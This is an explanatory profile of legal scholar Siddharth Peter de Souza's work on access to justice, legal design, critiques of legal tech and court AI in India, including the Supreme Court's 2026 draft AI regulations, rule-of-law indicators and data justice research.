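# Siddharth Peter de Souza on AI, Law and Justice in the Global South

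## De Souza's career, Justice Adda and the 2021 book on access to justice

Siddharth Peter de Souza is a legal scholar who teaches at the University of Warwick in England. He studies how technology and data change people's dealings with the law, and who gets to write the rules for both. He founded Justice Adda, a social venture in India that turns legal material into pictures, games and plain text. Much of his work concerns the Global South, the countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere that are home to most of the world's people. Many are former colonies. He and his co-authors mostly call these countries the "majority world".

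De Souza studied law at the University of Delhi and at Cambridge, where he took a master's degree in 2015/16. According to the University of Warwick's *Siddharth de Souza* profile, he worked as a judicial clerk at the High Court of Delhi and held a fellowship at the Max Planck Foundation for International Peace and the Rule of Law in Heidelberg. His doctorate at Humboldt University in Berlin, which he later published as a book, was on the indicators used to score countries on the rule of law. He then joined the Global Data Justice project at Tilburg University in the Netherlands as a postdoctoral researcher, and in January 2025 he became assistant professor in AI and society at Warwick. He has also advised the United Nations Development Programme on data exchange systems and the International Development Law Organization on digital policy. The University of Hong Kong's *Siddharth de Souza*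 page lists him as a visitor in May 2026.

His early work centres on access to justice. De Souza and Maximilian Spohr (2021), in *Technology, Innovation and Access to Justice*, define this as people's ability to address their everyday legal problems, such as those involving rent, an inheritance, a divorce or a lost job, through law, courts or other forums. People often use the phrase more narrowly, to mean a lawyer and a day in court. The definition includes other forums because state courts are seldom the only authority people recognise. De Souza's research starts from legal pluralism, the presence of several legal orders in one society, such as state, customary and religious law. Legal tech, the other term that runs through his work, covers software that delivers or supports legal services, from contract automation to tools for courts.

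### Justice Adda and the illustrated cases

Justice Adda was running by February 2017, when it joined the Grassroots Justice Network, whose *Justice Adda* profile places it in New Delhi. Cambridge Judge Business School lists it among the school's past ventures. The school's *Justice Adda* page describes a team of lawyers, designers, coders and social scientists who make infographics, instruction manuals, animations, websites and apps for organisations that need legal content in plain language. The team seeks work from public bodies, charities and companies, and its work is meant for ordinary citizens, mainly in South Asia.

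*Sabha* is a free board game about the Indian Parliament that anyone can download and print. Players act as MPs and try to pass a bill. Justice Adda spent nine months developing it with support from the Hanns Seidel Foundation India, as Deepak Dhawan reports in *Parliament Board Game 'Sabha'*, and launched it in Delhi and Bangalore in January 2023. A 79-page toolkit for readers aged 15 to 24 followed a year later. De Souza, Aparna Mehrotra and Naomi Jose wrote its opening chapter, on rights at home, at school, at work and in public places. According to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Law and Everyday Life* summary, the rest gives practical information on how to meet a lawyer, what happens on arrest, and a crime victim's entitlement to a free copy of the police report. De Souza also worked with Payal Chandra, Rachit Sharma and Varsha Aithala to illustrate Justice Adda's own terms and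 conditions.

Justice Adda's best-documented project is a collection of illustrated court judgments, made with the Indian legal tech company Manupatra and released in English in February 2018. According to the Grassroots Justice Network's *Illustrated Cases of the Supreme Court of India* (2018), the purpose was to put the court's language into a form that citizens could understand and use when they want to know their rights. The collection covers 50 constitutional cases on subjects such as the environment, labour, gender and sexuality, and child rights. Manupatra Academy's *Illustrated Cases* page shows that these include *Kesavananda Bharati*, the 1973 ruling that Parliament may not remove the basic structure of the constitution by amendment.

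Lawyers and designers worked on each case together. They decided that a lay reader would need the facts, the questions of law and the court's ruling from the judgment, then summarized these in everyday words and added drawings. This format leaves little room for the judges' reasoning or dissents, which a lawyer would look for first, but it helps newcomers approach a text that few non-lawyers would otherwise read.

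The first edition was in English, so for more than five years a project for ordinary citizens was of no use to those who did not read the language. Translations into Hindi, Urdu, Marathi, Malayalam and Bengali appeared only in November 2023, on India's Constitution Day. Youth Ki Awaaz (2023), whose Awaaz Initiative joined the project that April, explained that the partners found a lead for each language and that the leads picked ten interns to work with them. Bar and Bench's *Manupatra launches multilingual illustrated e-Book on 50 prominent Supreme Court Constitutional cases* gives the same history.

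### The reasoning behind the drawings

De Souza sets out his thinking in "Communicating the Law", his chapter in the 2021 book. The chapter grew from his 2018 blog post, *Vernacularizing the law*, and begins with the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between *niti*, justice as correct institutions and rules, and *nyaya*, justice as people actually live it. A country can have a sound constitution and excellent courts while most of its citizens cannot read the laws and judgments they produce.

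De Souza argues that legal language perpetuates itself. The drafter of a lease, for example, tries to protect landlord and tenant against events that may never happen, so the document takes one expert to write and another to explain to the two people who signed it. De Souza asks how much of this protects the client and how much justifies the lawyer's fee. Judgments have a related problem, because a judge may be addressing the parties, the public, other scholars or posterity. De Souza cites Vicki Waye's analysis of Australian judges, who often end up writing for one another and for each other's legal advisers. This serves the parties worst, although they have the most pressing need to understand the decision.

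His remedy is to "vernacularise" the law, which means drafting it from the start for the people it will affect. Lawyers tend to object that this dumbs the law down. De Souza thinks this objection is persuasive because people simplify legal texts after writing them. When someone shortens a finished judgment, critics compare it with the original and call whatever is missing lost nuance. If judges and drafters wrote with the end user in mind, accessibility would be part of the document instead of being added by a later interpretation.

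He also thinks law does not always have to be text. His best example is Comic Contracts, a South African project by the lawyer Robert de Rooy, in which workers who cannot read sign an agreement made of pictures that show them and their employer as characters. Fruit pickers, farm workers and hotel kitchen staff each have their own version. Justice Adda has also made a film to explain the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals to children, using short phone videos it asked children in ten countries to record about what the goals meant to them.

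The argument is stronger for contracts than for judgments. A fruit picker's contract has two main readers, and if both understand it the same way, it has largely served its purpose (although Odunoluwa Longe notes elsewhere in de Souza and Spohr's volume that no court had yet tested a comic contract). A Supreme Court ruling also guides later courts, which need the detail to know how widely it applies. De Souza grants that lawyers and academics are legitimate readers and that no judge can please everyone, but he does not explain how a judgment written primarily for the parties would still work as precedent. The illustrated cases avoid this problem because they accompany the judgment rather than replace it. By his own reasoning, though, they are second best because they simplify a judgment after it is written, which he says exposes them to the charge of losing nuance.

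It is hard to say whether these products work. De Souza reports one piece of feedback on the illustrated cases, that the language could be simpler still, but doesn't say who gave it or how many people he asked. He offers no test of what readers understood, no figures on who used the collection, and no example of someone acting on it. The partners' announcements describe aims and offer no such evidence either. Dhawan describes enthusiastic players at the launch events for *Sabha* and a plan to give out 100 sets, but this account appeared on the website of the foundation that supported the game, and enthusiasm at a launch is weak evidence of learning. The products may well do what their makers hope, but de Souza writes that producers of legal content should prototype it and test whether it works before they finalise it. A cheap, basic trial would give some readers the illustrated case and others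 an ordinary summary, then ask both groups what the court decided.

### The 2021 book

"Communicating the Law" is one of 17 chapters in the collection that de Souza edited with Spohr, a policy adviser at the Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom in Berlin. The collection came out of a conference that the foundation paid for at Humboldt University on 28 and 29 November 2018. Edinburgh University Press published the book in January 2021 and made it free to read online.

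The editors complain that the debate about the future of law has focused on the areas that attract money. By one count they cite, investors put $1.6 billion into legal tech in 2018, 713 per cent more than the year before. Big law firms were the first to adopt the new tools. Scholars and policymakers gave much less attention to what the same technology might do for a tenant or a dismissed worker.

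They contrast this with the "justice gap", a 2019 estimate by the Task Force on Justice, a group of international organisations, that more than 5 billion people lack meaningful access to justice. The Task Force counted 253 million people living in extreme injustice such as slavery, statelessness or conflict, 1.5 billion with legal problems they could not solve, and 4.5 billion excluded from the protections and opportunities that law provides, for instance because they had no legal identity or proof of housing. These groups add up to more than 6 billion, so many people must fall into more than one. An app that explains the law cannot provide what people in the third and by far the largest group lack, such as the identity documents some of them need.

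De Souza and Spohr propose three steps towards closing the gap. The first is to map what technology has arrived in each part of the legal world and who is behind it. The second, which they call embedding access and empowerment, is to ask whether each change helps people understand procedures and lowers their costs, or makes decisions less transparent. The third, plugging the gap, concerns the conditions under which useful inventions spread. The editors want lawyers to work with technologists, business people and communicators, and government to work with companies, charities and universities. They also want regulation and funding that let people take risks.

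The most portable part of their introduction is a set of questions to put to any legal product:

- Does it increase the user's agency, meaning the power to make choices and take control of one's own affairs?
- Does it improve outcomes, so that the user's dispute actually reaches a solution?
- Can it adapt as the needs of its users change?

These are good questions, but the editors don't say how to measure agency or what to do when the answers conflict, which can easily happen. DoNotPay, a British service they mention, helped people fight parking tickets, and a driver could get a fine cancelled without learning any law. By contrast, the illustrated Supreme Court cases may leave readers better able to stand up for themselves, but they don't resolve anyone's dispute.

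The book has four parts, on the private sector, government, civil society and legal education. Its contributors work in countries including Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and Australia. Their outlooks differ, and Maurits Barendrecht of the Hague Institute for Innovation of Law, who wrote the foreword, calls the result "a menu of options, rather than a clear unified framework".

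Longe, a Nigerian lawyer, is among the hopeful. In a 2018 survey that Longe cites, about 73 per cent of Nigerians had legal problems, and only two in ten people took theirs to formal institutions. Local founders have built services around these habits. LawPadi, a legal information site, launched its first chatbot about divorce because stigma in Nigeria made people reluctant to raise the subject with a lawyer. DIYlaw, which Longe co-founded, sells automated documents together with fixed-price meetings with a lawyer, since many customers run their businesses offline and only about 40 per cent of Nigerians had a bank account or mobile money. In Uganda, Barefoot Law began as a law student's Facebook group with 100 members and grew to more than 16,000 online followers. It also gives free advice by text message, radio and television.

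Roger Smith, a British legal aid expert whose chapter follows Longe's, expects less of digital tools. He writes that they have had far less effect on access to justice than on commercial law, and that perhaps they never should have as much. David Dickson recounts in the Law Society of Scotland's *Book reviews* (2021) that Smith looked at four examples of digital justice from around the world and concluded that none had yet met its full promise. Smith argues that some people in every country will be unable to use digital services and must have alternatives.

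Longe and Smith both know that many people are offline. Longe treats this as a design problem, which a founder can work around with text messages, radio and a lawyer on hand. Smith sees it as a lasting limit, and thinks older kinds of help have to survive alongside the new ones. One of Longe's own figures supports Smith's view, at least for Nigeria in 2018, when fewer than 10 per cent of people sought and got legal information from electronic or printed media, including the internet. De Souza and Spohr also lean towards Smith's view in their introduction, citing a study by The Engine Room, a non-profit, which found that technology supplements in-person support but does not replace it.

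Monika Zalnieriute, Lyria Bennett Moses and George Williams, three Australian legal scholars, warn that when governments automate decisions about people, opaque or inconsistent systems and the human bias built into them can damage the rule of law. Better access would not solve this problem, because a citizen with a good phone and a fast connection is no safer from it than anyone else.

Dickson, a Scottish reviewer writing in the Law Society of Scotland journal, called the book "impressively wide-ranging" and thought nearly every lawyer would be better informed for reading it. He noted that much of the discussion echoes Richard Susskind, the British writer who has forecast the automation of legal work since the 1990s. Smith's realism appealed to him most. He did not discuss de Souza's chapter, but one of his remarks bears on it. He wrote that open access to primary sources such as legislation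 is a good thing but does not necessarily lead to knowledge, still less to expertise.

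## The critique of legal tech solutionism and AI in India's courts

The 2021 book treated technology mostly as an opportunity. De Souza, one of its editors, called for a slower approach in a paper he wrote alone, *The Spread of Legal Tech Solutionism and the Need for Legal Design* (2022). He argued that legal tech often offers generic fixes for structural barriers to justice. He calls this legal tech solutionism. The idea comes from Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, who objects to treating messy social problems as neat ones that the right algorithm can solve.

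### From efficiency to theatre

The argument starts with sellers of legal tech, who talk about productivity, cost and scale. The pandemic added to demand because courts and law offices had to work remotely. Buyers who think in these terms tend to describe their problem in a form that software can handle. For example, they may treat a court's backlog as a scheduling problem, although the cause may be unfilled judges' posts or litigants who can't afford to keep travelling to hearings. The software may then work as promised without addressing the cause.

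De Souza thinks the damage goes beyond wasted money. People without a device or digital skills can lose access to a service. The public may not understand the code, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for the results. Developers' assumptions and old data carry existing inequalities into new decisions. Courts that get their digital systems from companies come to depend on those companies. He also borrows the phrase "technology theatre" from the writer Sean McDonald to describe a government that adopts a tool to make people feel it is solving a problem, while doing nothing that would solve it.

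His evidence of harm comes mainly from policing and sentencing. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran American police data on drug crime through a predictive policing algorithm. The algorithm used no personal information, only the type, place and time of each crime, yet it targeted Black neighbourhoods more often than white ones because it reproduced the bias in the police records. De Souza also cites ProPublica's finding that software American courts used to predict reoffending wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risks.

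The Indian example is a study by Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan of the Delhi police's predictive system. As de Souza reports it, they found three kinds of bias:

- Historical bias came from categories that go back to colonial registers.
- Representation bias came from the way the data represented communities according to their locality.
- Measurement bias arose because the system ignored how policing itself varies from place to place. A heavily patrolled street will produce more recorded crime than a street the police seldom visit, even if people on both break the law equally often.

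Better software could perhaps correct for the number of patrols, but it could not so easily fix the colonial categories, because someone has to decide whether the police should sort people that way at all. De Souza objects that a predictive tool replaces this debate and any inquiry into why people commit crimes.

### Legal design and the fruit picker's contract

De Souza's alternative is legal design, which means basing legal documents, services and systems on users' needs, then testing and revising them with users. It covers both what users see and the underlying rules and procedures.

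De Souza uses the Kindle's terms and conditions as an example of what happens without it. In 2017 Choice, an Australian consumer group, hired an actor to read all 73,198 words aloud, which took nine hours. A technical fix might nudge customers to accept the terms faster, but de Souza asks whom Amazon wrote them for and who benefits from them. He regards their density as a design choice that protects one party. He also describes an experiment in London in which a company offered free Wi-Fi to anyone who would give up their first-born child for "the duration of eternity", and six people signed up.

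Comic Contracts, the South African picture contracts that he praised in the 2021 book, take the opposite approach. The version for ClemenGold, a citrus brand, shows the type of work, the hours, the pay, the length of the job and the options in a dispute. It is legally binding, and workers can check its terms without relying on the employer's account.

Legal design has four phases, which a picker's contract can illustrate, although de Souza does not say whether de Rooy worked in this order. In the immersion phase, designers spend time with users and would learn that many pickers cannot read what they sign. In the framing phase, they define the problem. If contracts take too long to draw up, automation may be the answer, but if one side cannot understand them, automation would produce contracts faster without making them easier to understand. In the ideation phase, the designers collect many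 possible answers, perhaps a recording, simpler prose or drawings, before choosing one. In the iteration phase, they show pickers a prototype and redraw the pictures that the pickers misread.

De Souza adds three demands, the first of which is usability. He takes this from Donald Norman, the design theorist who complained of pushing doors he should have pulled. A well-designed object makes its use obvious, and a contract can do the same. One library of contract designs uses "swimlanes", parallel columns that set out each party's rights and duties, with shared responsibilities in between. Stefania Passera found that readers understood a contract better with diagrams than with prose alone.

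He also wants users to help make the product. In Learned Hands, a game from Stanford's Legal Design Lab, players read stories posted on sites such as Reddit and say whether they contain, for instance, a housing or family law problem. Their answers train an algorithm to recognise legal problems described in ordinary people's words instead of lawyers' categories.

The last demand is to design for many worlds, because people deal with law in different ways and no product suits everyone. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar who is trans, describes an airport scanner that flags their body as suspicious whether the agent selects "male" or "female". The machine has no category that fits, so more careful staff would not solve the problem. De Souza warns that exported legal tech may likewise be built on one country's legal concepts as if they applied everywhere.

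### Weak points in the argument

The policing and sentencing cases are good reasons to distrust tools that the state uses on people, but they are much weaker evidence about tools that people use for themselves. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice has chosen to use it and can ignore the answer, while residents of a neighbourhood that an algorithm has marked for patrols have no such choice. Exclusion and dependence can arise with both kinds of tool, for example if a court replaces its help desk with an app.

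Most of the successes involve little or no new technology. Comic Contracts and swimlanes are ways of laying out a document. Another of de Souza's examples, a project by the design firm IDEO for the law firm Hogan Lovells, replaced a stiff annual review with ten-minute conversations every quarter. These examples are useful for showing that software is sometimes unnecessary, but they offer little guidance to someone who has to build it. Learned Hands does offer guidance, but its data comes from people who can describe their troubles online, who are unlikely to be those with the least access to justice.

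De Souza also does not measure whether legal design improves outcomes. His closest evidence is Passera's result, which concerns comprehension. He has no figures on whether pickers with a comic contract are paid correctly more often or do better in disputes. A worker with no other offer may understand a bad contract and sign it anyway. Legal design could itself become solutionism if designers treat low bargaining power as a communication problem.

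He also says little about people whose alternative is no help. Many of the people in the "justice gap" that the 2021 book described will not get a lawyer, however carefully legal tools are designed. A chatbot that gives the right court deadline nine times in ten would help most of its users, but someone given the wrong deadline might lose their home. Whether that is acceptable depends on what these people would otherwise have done and whether they can tell when the answer is wrong. De Souza published the article six months before ChatGPT appeared. Today's models can answer far more legal questions than the tools he had in mind, so people now lose more when such tools are delayed. But the models' fluency also makes their wrong answers harder to spot.

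The critique is strongest where an institution adopts technology on behalf of people who cannot refuse it. Courts are such institutions.

### Justice as a public service

India has been digitising its courts through the e-Courts programme. In June 2020 the e-Committee of the Supreme Court of India (2023) asked experts from Agami, DAKSH and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy to plan the programme's third phase. Their plan described justice as a service that courts would deliver alongside other public bodies, private companies and citizens' groups, and no longer only as a function of the state.

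De Souza, Aithala and John replied in a 30-page report for The Hindu Centre for Politics and Public Policy, *The Supreme Court of India's vision for e-Courts* (2021), which argued that justice should remain a public service. De Souza returned to the subject in a 2022 article. Supporters of splitting legal services into smaller parts and letting companies compete to provide them thought this would make justice cheaper and more efficient. He objected that there was too little discussion of how justice would remain a public function with public values. He added that courts were already growing more dependent on private suppliers, and that digitalisation often went ahead without regard to whether people had internet access or could use it.

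AI has since made these questions more pressing. The Supreme Court of India's *White Paper on AI* (November 2025) covers four tools in use at the court: SUPACE and LegRAA for legal research, SUVAS for translation and TERES for transcription. According to a Hindi news report by Jagran (2026), SUVAS translates judgments in more than 15 languages, while SUPACE is still experimental. Kerala's High Court has gone further and made Adalat AI compulsory across the state for recording witness statements.

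Translation is the use closest to de Souza's own work at Justice Adda. Research tools are riskier. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) points out that when SUPACE highlights certain precedents, neither the judge nor the parties can know why it chose them. Indian case law may also contain patterns of discrimination by caste, gender, class or religion, which a system trained on it could repeat. This is the same kind of historical bias as in the Delhi study, although here it has not yet been shown to occur.

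DAKSH's *AI for Justice* came out in February 2026, four months before the court published draft rules. DAKSH is not hostile to technology, having helped to plan the third phase of e-Courts, but it found that adoption depends largely on individual enthusiasts in overstretched courts and can falter when a judge retires or moves. It proposed that courts assess each tool by its risks and its effect on people's rights. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) makes the same point as de Souza about dependence, warning that courts rely more heavily on private providers when they lack standard ways to assess suppliers and monitor tools.

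### The draft regulations of 2026

Courts had a more immediate reason to act. The Supreme Court's AI rules followed the discovery of fake, AI-generated judgments in legal proceedings, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* (2026). On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India released its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) as a draft and invited comments until 15 July. Jagran still described them as a draft on 24 November. Even a final text would not bind every court at once, because the Chief Justice of India would bring it into force for the Supreme Court and each High Court's chief justice would do so for the courts below.

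The draft addresses much of de Souza's concern about prediction. It bans courts from using AI to score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, to judge eligibility for bail or to assess a witness's credibility. That would rule out the sentencing software he criticised. A judge must make every decision, and no official may relax these bans. With human supervision, courts may use AI for transcription, translation, scheduling, legal research and chatbots that explain procedure.

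One of the draft's bans, on any "opaque, or unexplainable" system that may materially affect a party's rights, may be hard to apply. A mistranslated pleading or a missed precedent can certainly affect those rights, and modern translation and research tools generally run on the kind of model that the draft describes as a black box. A strict reading of the ban would therefore forbid some of the uses that the draft permits elsewhere, while a loose reading would not protect people from much.

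The draft also contains a presumption in favour of "responsible" AI adoption. Courts must actively look for tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delays or make administration more efficient, and anyone who refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons. In *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, written for the Alternative Law Forum, a group of Indian lawyers, Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want the court to delete this rule. They argue that it shifts the burden of proof from those who promote AI to those who urge caution, without evidence that AI improves justice. They propose first studying how courts already use AI, then running pilots in a few courts and publishing an independent assessment. They don't cite de Souza, but they too warn against "technological solutionism".

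They overstate the rule slightly when they call it a mandate for officers to use AI, since the official who supervises a tool may reject anything it produces. Their main objection is sound, though. The Supreme Court of India's draft requires an impact assessment before a court approves a tool. The assessment must cover training data, bias, security and explainability, but it need not cover whether the tool helps anyone. Trials in a controlled setting are optional. A court could therefore check a tool carefully for harm and adopt it without measuring its benefit or answering de Souza's question about what problem the technology solves.

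The draft does more to control private suppliers than de Souza's critique might suggest. Companies would need written approval, could not reuse court data for other purposes and would have to document how they trained their models. If a company builds a tool with court data, the court must own the tool or hold a permanent free licence to it. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R still fear "corporate capture", because India has little public capacity to develop advanced AI and courts could come to rely on foreign companies for research, transcription and translation. They would rather have public universities and the government's National Informatics Centre build the systems. The draft allows this, since it directs the courts' own committees to develop tools, but it does not give public systems priority.

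Courts would audit their tools in-house at least once a year and could not give source code or datasets to any outside party for an audit off the premises. This protects confidential case files, but the public would have to trust that each court had examined its own tools properly. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R doubt that court staff will have the expertise to evaluate complex systems that private companies own.

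The draft differs most from legal design in who takes part. Judges, a ministry official, advocates, an academic and experts in fields such as finance and cybersecurity would sit on the national body in charge, but the draft reserves no place for litigants or the groups that represent them. Courts' AI committees may ask universities, researchers and companies for suggestions, and again the draft leaves out the people whose cases the tools would affect. It does tell courts not to widen digital divides. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R describe clients who cannot read and struggle with basic functions on their phones. De Souza's immersion phase would begin with these people, for whom a chatbot that explains procedure could be one more obstacle.

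Remedies are also narrow. A party may apply to the court for an order if a banned use of AI causes harm. Unless the High Court sets up its own procedure, someone harmed by a permitted use, such as a faulty translation, would have to complain to the national body, which can only recommend action, or look for a remedy in other law. Lawyers who practise before the Supreme Court have also called for caution, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

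None of these rules would cover the Delhi police, because they apply only to courts, tribunals and similar bodies. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2025) records that the Delhi police use facial recognition in investigations, and that India had no law specifically on AI as of September 2025. In August 2026 petitioners asked the Supreme Court for guidelines on how central and state governments use AI. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* that the judges declined and asked the central government to consider the request.

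## Rule-of-law indicators and data justice research at Tilburg

Governments and aid donors often rely on international rankings to decide what is wrong with a country's legal system. In his doctoral book, *Designing Indicators for a Plural Legal World* (2022), de Souza argues that these rankings poorly describe countries where state courts are only one of several places to take a dispute.

The makers of an index break the abstract idea of the rule of law into parts, such as clean government or affordable courts. They ask lawyers and members of the public about each part, convert the answers into numbers on one scale and average them. Sociologists call this commensuration, turning unlike things into amounts of the same thing. It lets a reader quickly compare Ghana with Norway, but the comparison rests on what the makers have already decided a good legal system consists of.

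De Souza suspects that rule-of-law indicators tend to be designed with a Western state in mind. A widow in rural India who falls out with her husband's brothers over land might go to a civil court, a village council, a religious body or a respected relative, or to several of these. An index that covers only the court will miss most of what happens to her. It also gives a government that wants a better score a reason to spend money on courts, whether or not she would ever use one.

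The World Justice Project, a non-profit in Washington, surveys households and legal experts for its Rule of Law Index. Each country gets a score between 0 and 1, the average of eight factors. One of these is civil justice, which includes whether people can afford the courts and how long cases take. A ninth factor, informal justice, covers customary and religious forums, but the project says it leaves this out of the scores because it has found no reliable way to compare such varied forums across countries. Where most disputes go to a village council, the civil justice score therefore describes only a minority of them.

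De Souza would start from the people with the dispute. His alternative, which he calls a "justice capabilities framework", maps how they resolve their grievances through competing forums. The name refers to Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges a society by what people are actually able to do and be. For the widow, the question would be whether she had a forum she understood, could reach and could refuse.

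This is better than asking whether she was satisfied, because a woman who expects nothing from a village council may be content with a quarter of what she is legally entitled to. But it is harder to measure, because court cases that people never felt able to bring leave no record.

Governments respond to common measures, as defenders of these measures can point out, but India's record suggests that a country can climb a ranking without fixing its courts. India's government openly aimed for the top 50 in the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking and set up special commercial courts in 2015, and the country rose from 142nd place to 63rd in five years. In the 2020 edition, however, India still ranked 163rd out of 190 for enforcing contracts. The World Bank dropped the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for China and other countries.

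Comparison is still useful, and de Souza relies on it himself. His book opens with the Task Force on Justice's estimate of the justice gap, a global indicator that counts people's problems instead of grading their courts. Researchers could likewise build an index by asking people everywhere whether their dispute ended, what it cost and whether they had a choice of forum, without assuming that the forum was a court. This index would lose detail about local institutions but keep much of the pressure on governments.

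### Data justice

De Souza took this concern with who decides what to count to Tilburg University, where he applied it to data more widely. Data justice is the view that principles of social justice, and not mainly market aims, should govern data technologies. Linnet Taylor, who leads this research at Tilburg, set out three pillars in 2017. Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all*, summarise them as follows:

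- People should control when data makes them visible. Someone may want to appear on the electoral roll or a list of benefit claimants but not in an advertiser's profile.
- People should be free to turn down a technology, and to set the terms on which they take part in data markets.
- Governments should protect people from harm, because nobody can guard against a system they cannot see.

The last of these goes against much current practice, which leaves people to protect themselves by reading a privacy notice and clicking "agree".

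Taylor led the Global Data Justice project from 2018 to 2023. Its researchers studied how people in different regions argue about data, and looked for principles that could apply across those regions. This search is in some tension with de Souza's doubts about universal measures, although the pillars describe what people should be able to do and leave open which institutions should make it possible. De Souza worked mostly with Taylor, Aaron Martin and Joan López Solano, and the four of them wrote the two studies described next.

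### Technology companies in the pandemic

The team's research on the pandemic began with *Digital disruption or crisis capitalism?* (2022), a 55-page report for the European Artificial Intelligence Fund, co-written by Franklyn Ohai. The researchers documented how technology companies moved into health, education, security, transport, payments and identity systems in Europe. They called such a move a "sector transgression" when a company's business model, practices and ethics clashed with those of the people already working in the field.

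The research focused on defence, intelligence and security companies that found new uses for their products in areas such as health and education. Palantir, a well-known example, built its business on software for intelligence agencies and the military, then began handling pandemic data for England's health service in 2020 for £1. In 2023 a group led by Palantir won a seven-year contract with the health service worth £330 million.

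The team found opportunism among suppliers, but governments were also responsible, because they used the emergency to privatise services and delegate public functions. In *Why are sector transgressions so hard to govern?*, a short commentary that draws on Europe's experience, Taylor, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons why campaigners found this difficult to resist.

Companies can use privacy and data protection to their own advantage. Apple and Google's contact-tracing system, for instance, kept data on people's phones, so a campaigner concerned only with privacy would have had little reason to object. But the system also let two companies set the terms on which health authorities could trace infections. Britain dropped its own centralised app in June 2020, after it had worked poorly on iPhones.

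Another factor is that governments relaxed their controls on private provision, which made many of these moves legal. A third is that large companies could immediately offer cheap, efficient infrastructure, and governments accepted political and economic dependence in return. Taylor and colleagues also found that the public became less resistant to private companies taking over public tasks, and that procurement became less transparent.

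The team recommended that campaigners and their funders use "naming, blaming and claiming", which means identifying a transgression, working out who is responsible, and then making a claim through lawsuits, documentation or public campaigns. But a lawsuit generally requires that someone broke the law, and the team found that governments had often made the transgression lawful. That leaves documentation and campaigning, which are slower and can't force anyone to cancel a contract. Taylor, Martin and colleagues later acknowledged that data protection, competition and administrative law had all proved inadequate, and called for a rights-based approach that could detect these transgressions and provide remedies.

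A health ministry with few programmers could not have built a national data system in March 2020, and more people might have died if it had refused outside help. This is a good reason for an emergency contract, but a much weaker one for keeping the company on for years afterwards without an open debate.

De Souza and his colleagues have since taken the idea beyond Europe. *Transgressive Tech* (2026), which he edited with Ouejdane Sabbah, López Solano, Taylor, Martin and Ohai, includes cases on border technology in Greece, payments in India and COVID apps that displaced Colombia's public health surveillance system. One contributor, Marda, whose study of the Delhi police de Souza had cited in 2022, disputes the basic picture. She argues that companies not only cross into existing sectors but also create demand in the public sector by inventing needs that only their technology can meet. She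 adds that in South and South-East Asia the shifts behind this began before the pandemic. If she is right, a regulator who watches for companies crossing a sector's boundary will act too late, because the companies will already have helped to set that boundary.

### Comparing ways to govern data

The European Parliament's science and technology panel commissioned *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* while the EU was preparing its AI Act, Data Governance Act and Data Act. Lopez Solano and colleagues compared laws, policy papers and pilot schemes from several regions, then judged the EU's plans against their own benchmarks.

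They found that most governments treat data as an asset and differ mainly over whose asset it is. China and Russia put state security first. In India, a parliamentary committee called data an asset of "national importance" in 2021 and wanted it stored inside the country. Singapore focuses on legal certainty for companies and places no controls on the state's use of data. The EU gives individuals more rights, but Boucher (2022) notes in *STOA study on data governance through a data justice perspective* that the dominant approach in Europe also treats data as an asset.

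Many of these systems also divide data into personal data, which the law protects, and non-personal data, which companies can trade more freely. The study's best examples show this division failing. During attacks on civilians in South Sudan, satellite images showed settlements but no identifiable people. According to Lopez Solano and colleagues, militias hacked the images and used them to find communities they had not yet attacked. In the Dutch child benefit scandal, officials flagged families for fraud based on attributes such as dual nationality. The authors describe the scandal as bad public policy that happened to run on digital records, though the press blamed automation.

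India's plan to link police, prison and court records in one database is relevant to de Souza's criticism of the e-Courts programme. The Supreme Court's e-Committee wanted a "seamless exchange of live data". The authors warn that police registers of repeat offenders have a caste bias, which linking the records would spread to the other institutions. A court may be unable to check how the police made an entry in these registers.

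The study then reviews six alternatives, most of them still pilots or proposals.

| Model | Who governs the data | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data trust | A public body | Barcelona's 2018 plan, which put data-sharing clauses in public contracts | Expensive to maintain |
| Data collaborative | An independent third party, for companies and public bodies | More than 200 cases in a New York University database | Companies can dominate the third party |
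| Data commons | A community or sector, under shared rules | Proposals for health and scientific data | Nobody has fully achieved it |
| Data cooperative | Its members | Ride-hailing drivers and photographers who run their own platforms | Members may have unequal power |
| Indigenous data sovereignty | An Indigenous people | Māori agreement with New Zealand's statistics office | Slow to spread beyond official statistics |
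| Personal data sovereignty | Individuals, through intermediaries | Digital identity that people hold themselves | Still treats data as a commodity |

None of these works as a general solution. Large technology companies have already used the language of trusts and stewardship to gain control of data in other regions, so the authors want governments to choose a public goal first, such as fair access to housing, and then pick the tool. They propose four benchmarks for judging any arrangement:

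- Public goods: do the benefits go mainly to the public? South Africa handed welfare payments to a private company in 2012, and the authors report that deceptive offers from its subsidiaries left many recipients destitute.
- Inclusiveness: do the protections cover migrants, people abroad and those least able to claim their rights?
- Contestability and accountability: can people object, refuse and obtain redress?
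- Global responsibility: what do the rules do to people elsewhere? When WhatsApp changed its privacy policy in 2021, Europeans could opt out of sharing data with Facebook and Indians could not.

The authors thought the EU's plans fell short of these benchmarks because they were too fragmented and too focused on markets. A single platform might violate rights, build a monopoly and trade unfairly, but separate laws would deal with each problem. They recommended a constitutional approach, which would test every new law by whether it limits private and public power and gives people the means to challenge that power. They also wanted public computing infrastructure, and a role in oversight for municipalities, associations and interest groups alongside the overworked central regulators. Local bodies might notice small harms that add up over time, for example through a run of similar complaints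 from one housing estate.

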